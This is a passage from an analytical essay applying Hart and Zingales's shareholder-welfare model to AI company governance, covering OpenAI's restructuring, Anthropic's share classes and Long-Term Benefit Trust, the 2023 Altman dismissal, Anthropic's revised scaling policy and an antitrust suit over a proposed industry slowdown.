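OpenAI began as a charity and later raised money through a for-profit arm that the charity controlled. In December 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have ended this control. In the open letter they signed in April 2025, Hart and Zingales asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan, demand answers from OpenAI about it, and ensure that the charity's board was independent. In May, OpenAI announced that the charity would stay in control.

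In August 2025, Hart signed a second open letter, which contained seven questions for OpenAI. They included whether the company would still have a legal duty to put its mission ahead of profit, whether the charity would keep full management control, and whether OpenAI would keep its caps on investors' profits. Both letters were about a charity's obligations to the public, and neither included a request to give shareholders a vote, so we can't infer from Hart's signature how he would apply his theory to OpenAI.

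OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, after negotiating terms with both attorneys general. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, and the charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove its directors. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.

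OpenAI's safety rule is stricter than anything in Hart and Zingales's model. Even a shareholder with a λ of 1 weighs damage against profit, and would release a model if delaying it would cost $10 billion and prevent only $5 billion of expected damage. Read literally, the rule gives the $10 billion no weight. But the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most work) benefits all of humanity, and directors who wanted to release a model could argue that humanity would benefit from having it sooner. The directors also have to decide which questions are about safety.

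The OpenAI Foundation resembles the Carlsberg Foundation in holding both a large financial stake and control. The stake gives it a reason to replace incompetent managers, but also makes caution expensive for the Foundation itself. OpenAI has one safeguard that Hart and Zingales's list leaves out: attorneys general supervise charities and can act if the Foundation neglects its purpose. In October 2025, almost all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the board they were meant to oversee, which weakened that oversight. OpenAI committed that within a year at least two of the Foundation's directors would not sit on that board.

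### Anthropic's structure at its listing

Anthropic went public in November 2026 with five classes of shares. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before it set the share price, describes them as part of a "novel capital and corporate governance structure".

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
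| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Staff other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) reports from the final prospectus that the general vote fills three of the seven board seats, so the founders can fill those three by themselves. The trust fills the other four, although one of its choices needs additional approval. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. That committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president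 and a co-founder, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

The founders' share is an extreme form of dual-class stock. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, puts each founder's ordinary holding at about 240 million shares. The founders together hold roughly a tenth of the company. They have each pledged to give away 80%, but the special share would keep its 50.1% even if they gave away nearly all of their ordinary stock. The special share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. KSL reports that the board then becomes staggered, with three-year terms for directors.

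Before then, ordinary shareholders could decide a general vote only if no majority of the founders agreed. The founders' votes would then be divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. This tie-break is the closest Anthropic comes to Hart and Zingales's preferred method.

The trust is the self-perpetuating board from Hart and Zingales's list, one level above the company's own board. This partly answers their worry about incompetent managers, because the trustees don't run Anthropic and can replace directors who perform badly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, so their influence comes mainly through the directors they choose. The trust also makes up for a weakness of benefit corporations, which is that the law permits their directors to favour safety but doesn't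 require it. Directors may be more willing to favour safety if people with no financial stake decide whether they keep their seats.

It is less clear whether the trustees are well placed to judge AI risk. At the listing, the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the trust a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

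### Who can override the trust

Mowshowitz also reads the filing as letting the founders and staff overrule the trust if they act together. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported in September that staff would receive shares with a tie-breaking vote on some corporate issues. If Mowshowitz is right, the trust can check the founders only when the staff don't side with them. Staff may care a great deal about safety, but many also own stock, and each founder's ordinary shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price.

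Outsiders have found it hard to establish the terms for ending the trust. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it disclosed that a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post from October 2026, a few weeks before the listing, found no such power in the company's charter. The charter required both the trust's agreement and a supermajority of several classes of shareholders to convert the trust's special share into an ordinary one. Any way to dissolve the trust without its agreement therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) called the trust opaque.

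Anthropic has also planned for the trust's share passing to someone not committed to the mission. According to KSL, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. But the new holder would choose most directors, and only shareholders could sue them.

### Have investors consented?

These structures rely mostly on devices that Hart and Zingales doubted, and they give ordinary shareholders almost no say. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares in its filing that their votes would generally not affect shareholder decisions or who sits on the board. It's therefore hard to defend either company by arguing that it does what its shareholders voted for.

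A better defence is that investors knew what they were buying. If the share price already reflects the mission, the seller bears its cost, which is $50 in the model, and the buyers have not been taxed in Friedman's sense. Most of the money from Anthropic's offering went to the company, so a lower price would have cost existing shareholders by diluting their stakes further. Those shareholders also had some say, because Anthropic asked them to approve the founders' special share, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

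The offer price does not suggest that the mission put investors off. The day before pricing, Anthropic was offering 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each. Anthropic (2026) then announced that it had priced 980 million at $83. The mission may still have lowered the price, since nobody can observe what investors would have paid for an identical company without one. But investors may also have expected the mission to cost them very little.

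A vague mission weakens the defence. Both a six-month delay and an immediate release could count as "responsible development" of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Until then, investors have to guess how much profit the directors would give up. In the model, investors who think the clean and dirty actions are equally likely will pay $125. That price is fair if the founders are equally unsure, but the buyers overpay by $25 if the founders already know they will choose clean.

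Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, investors consented to a milder policy than the one they may get. An investor could also make the opposite mistake, buying the shares partly because she trusts the company to be careful and then finding that it isn't. She would have no effective vote and little chance of winning in court. Undisclosed terms make both mistakes more likely, because investors who can't see how the trust might end can't tell how long its influence will last.

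The terms people consented to can also change later. OpenAI once warned investors in its for-profit arm to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", and it capped their returns. The 2025 restructuring replaced those capped interests with ordinary shares. Investors had little reason to complain because removing the cap benefited them, but people who had donated to the charity or gone to work for it because of those limits did not get the same benefit.

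Even well-informed consent shows only that the company has treated its investors fairly. An investor can accept the founders' control because the share price is attractive and still disagree with how they use it. If most of Anthropic's Class A shareholders wanted to delay a model and the board wanted to release it, having bought their shares at an attractive price would not give those shareholders a way to stop the release.

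## How employees, suppliers, guardians and rivals affect the mission

In Hart and Zingales's model, a company drifts from its mission because shareholders sell to a bidder who cares only about money. In November 2023, OpenAI's board faced no such bidder and no shareholder could remove it, but it still lost a fight over the company's direction in five days.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, reconstruct the events from press reports. By their account, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit parent dismissed another director, the chief executive Sam Altman, on 17 November, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the board. The remaining director, Greg Brockman, resigned in protest. Worries that Altman was releasing products too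 hastily apparently contributed to the dismissal, and personal tensions may have too.

Microsoft owned 49% of OpenAI's for-profit arm and heard of Altman's dismissal only moments before the public. It and other investors pressed privately for his return. When OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die, one replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". On 19 November Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team and promised jobs to the rest of OpenAI's staff. The next day about 700 of the 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. The board gave in on 22 November. All but one of the directors who had dismissed Altman left, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

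### Staff and suppliers who own shares

The Harvard Law Review chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) blames amoral drift on "superstakeholders", meaning indispensable employees and suppliers who hold large equity stakes. Salaried staff usually prefer a cautious employer, because they may lose their jobs if a gamble fails and gain little if it succeeds. But start-ups lack the cash to hire scarce talent, so they pay partly in shares, which give staff a large part of the gain from a successful gamble. Skilled AI developers also have little to fear from failure, since they can quickly find other work.

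Microsoft had a similar mix of interests. It owned a large stake in OpenAI, and much of its investment reportedly consisted of cloud computing credits. Altman once said that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

OpenAI's employees had a lot of money at stake in Altman's dismissal. After it, investors began to pull out of deals to buy employees' shares, and some considered valuing the company's equity at zero. After he returned, a sale of employees' shares went through in February 2024, valuing the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

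The letter is still weak evidence that the staff put profit ahead of safety, and the chapter presents its account as speculation. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, and Mira Murati, the board's first choice as interim chief executive. Press reports describe both as among the more safety-minded people at OpenAI. An employee who expected her colleagues to leave also had good reason to go with them, whatever she thought of Altman, because her shares in a company without staff would have been worth little. Shareholders in Hart and Zingales's takeover example face similar pressure when they expect everyone else to sell.

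A threat to leave is much stronger from employees than from investors. When an ethical shareholder sells, somebody else buys the shares, but OpenAI could not have replaced the 700 employees who threatened to quit. Employees who wanted their company to be more cautious could make the same threat.

The chapter groups Hart and Zingales with supporters of stakeholder governance, although their theory counts only the owners' preferences. This matters because superstakeholders are owners. If the people who held most of OpenAI's equity wanted Altman back, shareholder welfare theory would tend to favour them over the board, and what the chapter calls drift would be a company doing what its owners wanted. (The staff's influence came from their labour, though, and not from the number of shares each of them held.)

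One of the chapter's remedies is to tie employees' pay to safety. They would receive more shares after, say, three years if the company had met its safety goals, and fewer if there had been accidents. Somebody would have to measure safety, and a board that had itself drifted from the mission could set easy targets, so the chapter suggests an outside referee similar to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Timing is a harder problem because some dangers might appear only decades after the work that caused them, and few recruits would wait that long for their pay.

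The chapter's other remedy is debt that penalizes a company for leaving its mission. The company would not have to repay "corporate social responsibility bonds" if it met its social goals. "Flexible low yield paper" would pay little interest but turn into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, which would dilute existing shareholders' stakes. Either kind of debt would also raise cash to pay staff, so the company could give them fewer shares.

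Suppose a company sells $10 billion of these bonds and has to repay them only if it releases a model without doing the agreed safety work. If delaying the release would cost the company $10 billion, having to repay the bonds cancels the gain from releasing early. But if the company behaves well, the bondholders lose their $10 billion, so they are in effect paying for the delay. According to the chapter, few investors are likely to do this.

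The chapter assumes that AI companies are privately held and can't raise money from the ordinary, socially minded people in Hart and Zingales's theory. That stopped being true of Anthropic when it listed in November 2026. But selling the bonds to the public might not help much, because people in the 2017 model wouldn't buy a bond that loses money, just as they wouldn't buy a dirty company to clean it up.

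The listing also gives Anthropic's staff a public market for their shares, so they rely less on private sales that a boardroom crisis can stop. It does little to reduce the influence of suppliers. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, but as suppliers they could still withhold computing power.

### Guardians who answer to nobody

Fried and Reiter use the term "mission guardians" for self-appointed people who can override investors to protect a company's mission. Critics usually expect guardians to do too little, because founders, investors and staff all press them to put profit first. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen but, drawing on OpenAI's crisis, argue that guardians may also do too much, since nobody can replace them and they have no incentives tied to the mission.

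Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to a board of eleven, nine of whom would choose their own successors. The board looked after the social mission and the brand, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled money and operations. Disagreements stayed private for two decades. In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract because it objected to sales in Israeli-controlled territory beyond the country's 1967 borders. The independent directors had pushed for this over Unilever's objections.

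At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and the licensee sued. Unilever settled in 2022 by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories. His licence had been due to expire at the end of that year. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" because the guardians both hurt investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted.

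The harm to investors is hard to measure. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement, but it also published disappointing results. (Fried was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.)

Fried and Reiter also see "double trouble" at OpenAI. The directors risked wiping out the investors, Altman stayed, and Sutskever and Murati eventually left to start competing companies. But the investors did well, since OpenAI was valued at $80 billion three months later. It is unclear whether OpenAI became less safe, because the researchers might have left anyway and nobody knows what Altman would have done if the board had not acted.

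The two accounts of the crisis are compatible, since the directors took a drastic step and staff and Microsoft then forced them to reverse it. But the accounts support different reforms. The Harvard Law Review chapter would give staff a financial reason to support caution, whereas Fried and Reiter favour letting investors remove guardians who go too far.

Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's arrangement because it has given a supermajority of shareholders power over the trust since 2023. They call this power a "kill switch". They expect the threat of removal to stop guardians from acting unreasonably, but they accept that it also makes guardians more likely to do too little. Fried acknowledged in an interview for Gioino's *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026) that nobody had yet tested the arrangement.

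A board that investors can remove may not protect outsiders when they most need it. Fried and Reiter reply that investors would be unlikely to use the kill switch if humanity were at risk, or would hold back for fear of public criticism. But this assumes that investors would recognize the risk. If most investors think a catastrophe is much less likely than the trustees do, they will see a justified delay as unreasonable and have the power to end it. Lawsuits favour investors too. Anthropic's legal advisers say that large, long-standing shareholders can sue the trustees, but according to the Harvard Law Review chapter, shareholders have little reason to sue trustees who allow an unsafe strategy that makes money.

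Fried and Reiter's evidence comes from only three companies. They leave out Patagonia and Bosch, which have no outside investors, and Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk, which are each controlled by a trust or foundation that wants profits to spend on its own causes. They suggest that the same reasoning applies to other Danish companies with foundation owners, such as Carlsberg. If so, Hart and Zingales's example of a foundation that owns a brewer is weak evidence of how a foundation would behave when its mission requires it to give up profit.

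Of the three remaining companies, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI had guardians whom investors could not remove, and both had a public crisis. Two cases can show that such a crisis is possible, but not how likely it is. Ben & Jerry's arrangement also lasted twenty years before it broke down, and its directors failed partly because Unilever controlled the operations, which could mean that they had too little power. Fried and Reiter don't claim to know whether guardians whom investors can't remove would be good or bad for society.

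### Competition in the 2017 model

Fried and Reiter also doubt that guardians at one or two companies would do the public much good, because rivals would rush to take up any profitable projects those companies abandoned. People often argue more broadly that competition drives out good behaviour. Hart and Zingales found in their 2017 paper that it doesn't always do so.

They start with perfect competition, in which no company is large enough to affect the price. A company can produce up to a fixed quantity, each unit costs more to make cleanly, and the dirty method does the same damage however much the company produces. Suppose it can make 10 units, at $5 each by the dirty method or $10 each by the clean one, and the dirty method does $60 of damage. At a price of $20, this gives the profits of $150 and $100 from their main example. If other companies' dirty methods push the price down, the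 choice changes as follows:

| Market price | Dirty profit | Clean profit | λ needed to vote clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $150 | $100 | above 5/6 |
| $12 | $70 | $20 | above 5/6 |
| $8 | $30 | $0 (the company closes) | above 1/2 |
| $6 | $10 | $0 (the company closes) | above 1/6 |

The clean method costs shareholders $50 at any price above $10. Below $10, a clean company is better off closing, so choosing the clean method costs shareholders only the profit they would have made with the dirty one. That profit shrinks as the price falls, which makes a clean vote more likely.

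As caveats to this result, Hart and Zingales note that managers and workers may want the company to survive no matter what, and that shareholders may care less about ethics as they become poorer. The result is also a poor guide to advanced AI, which a few large companies dominate. When the price is low, a clean vote is a vote to shut down, and a safety-minded AI developer that shuts down also stops doing safety research.

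Hart and Zingales's case of two competitors is closer to AI. Companies A and B sell the same product, compete on price and can each supply the whole market. B has chosen the dirty method. If A chooses the clean one, B can undercut it, take all its customers and perhaps do great damage. If A chooses the dirty method, it makes money and may do less damage than B would have done. They leave open whether it is acceptable to do something bad if others would do it anyway.

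### When rivals would do the damage anyway

Hart and Zingales do not extend their voting rule to this case, but it is simple to do so. Let r be the share of the damage that rivals would cause even if the company chose the clean action. The clean action then prevents only the rest, and a shareholder votes for it when

λ > profit gap / (damage × (1 − r)).

If delaying a model costs $10 billion and release would do $100 billion of expected damage, the rule gives these results:

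| r | Damage that delay prevents | λ needed to vote for delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 billion | above 0.1 |
| 0.5 | $50 billion | above 0.2 |
| 0.8 | $20 billion | above 0.5 |
| 0.95 | $5 billion | above 2, so no λ is enough |

In the last row, nobody votes for delay because it costs more than the damage it prevents. If B is more reckless than A, r can be greater than 1, which means A's restraint increases the total damage.

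The extension assumes that shareholders care about the damage their company can prevent. Some may care more about not causing harm themselves, and would count that harm in full even if a rival is ready to cause it. For these shareholders, r is irrelevant and the threshold stays at 0.1.

Suppose five companies face this choice and could together prevent the whole $100 billion of damage if each gave up $10 billion. The threshold for a joint delay is then 50/100, or 0.5. A shareholder with a λ of 0.6 would vote for the joint delay, but would vote against a delay by her own company alone if r were 0.95.

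One company's restraint might also lower r by changing what rivals or governments do. A delay could show that a safeguard is practical, or persuade regulators that a danger is serious. Anthropic (2026) offers some evidence from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary safety framework it introduced in 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic has an interest in taking credit for this, and publishing a plan is a much smaller sacrifice for a rival than delaying a model. But even a modest effect on rivals could matter a great deal, because reducing r from 0.95 to 0.8 lowers the threshold from 2 to 0.5.

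### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company replaced this commitment on 24 February 2026. The new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one developer paused while less careful ones went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen.

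This is the argument that r is high. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations, and r is likely to be low in both. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and the promise lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has catastrophic risk under control, and it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. Neither promise applies if even one close rival is careless.

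Much therefore depends on who estimates r. Anthropic does this itself, and any company that wants to release a model has a reason to believe its rivals would do the same damage. Anthropic's board, which consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve changes to the policy, and shareholders have no vote on them.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, points out that earlier versions of the policy warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Both can be right, because the old promise was always revisable, but investors and employees who took it as firm had misjudged how much profit the company would give up.

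### The antitrust suit

Competition law may forbid AI companies from agreeing to slow down together, which would be the obvious answer if restraint by one company achieves little. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four paying AI subscribers sued the companies in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable.

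The alleged agreement was made largely in public. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging companies to cooperate on slowing down for safety. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each responded the same day that they agreed. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement by senior employees of several AI companies, who acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort. Amodei had raised the antitrust problem himself, and wrote that it would help if the government mediated such discussions or at least made them possible.

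The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, but that does little good when r is high. If they are right about the law, companies cannot legally agree to slow down together, even though that could work. Public statements of support might not count as an agreement, however, and companies would not need one if a government required them all to slow down.

The plaintiffs' suspicion of private agreements also has some basis in Hart and Zingales's model. A joint slowdown could save each company a lot of money on research and computing without losing it customers to the others. If the slowdown raised profits, even shareholders with a λ of zero would vote for it, so shareholder support would not show that it benefited anyone else.
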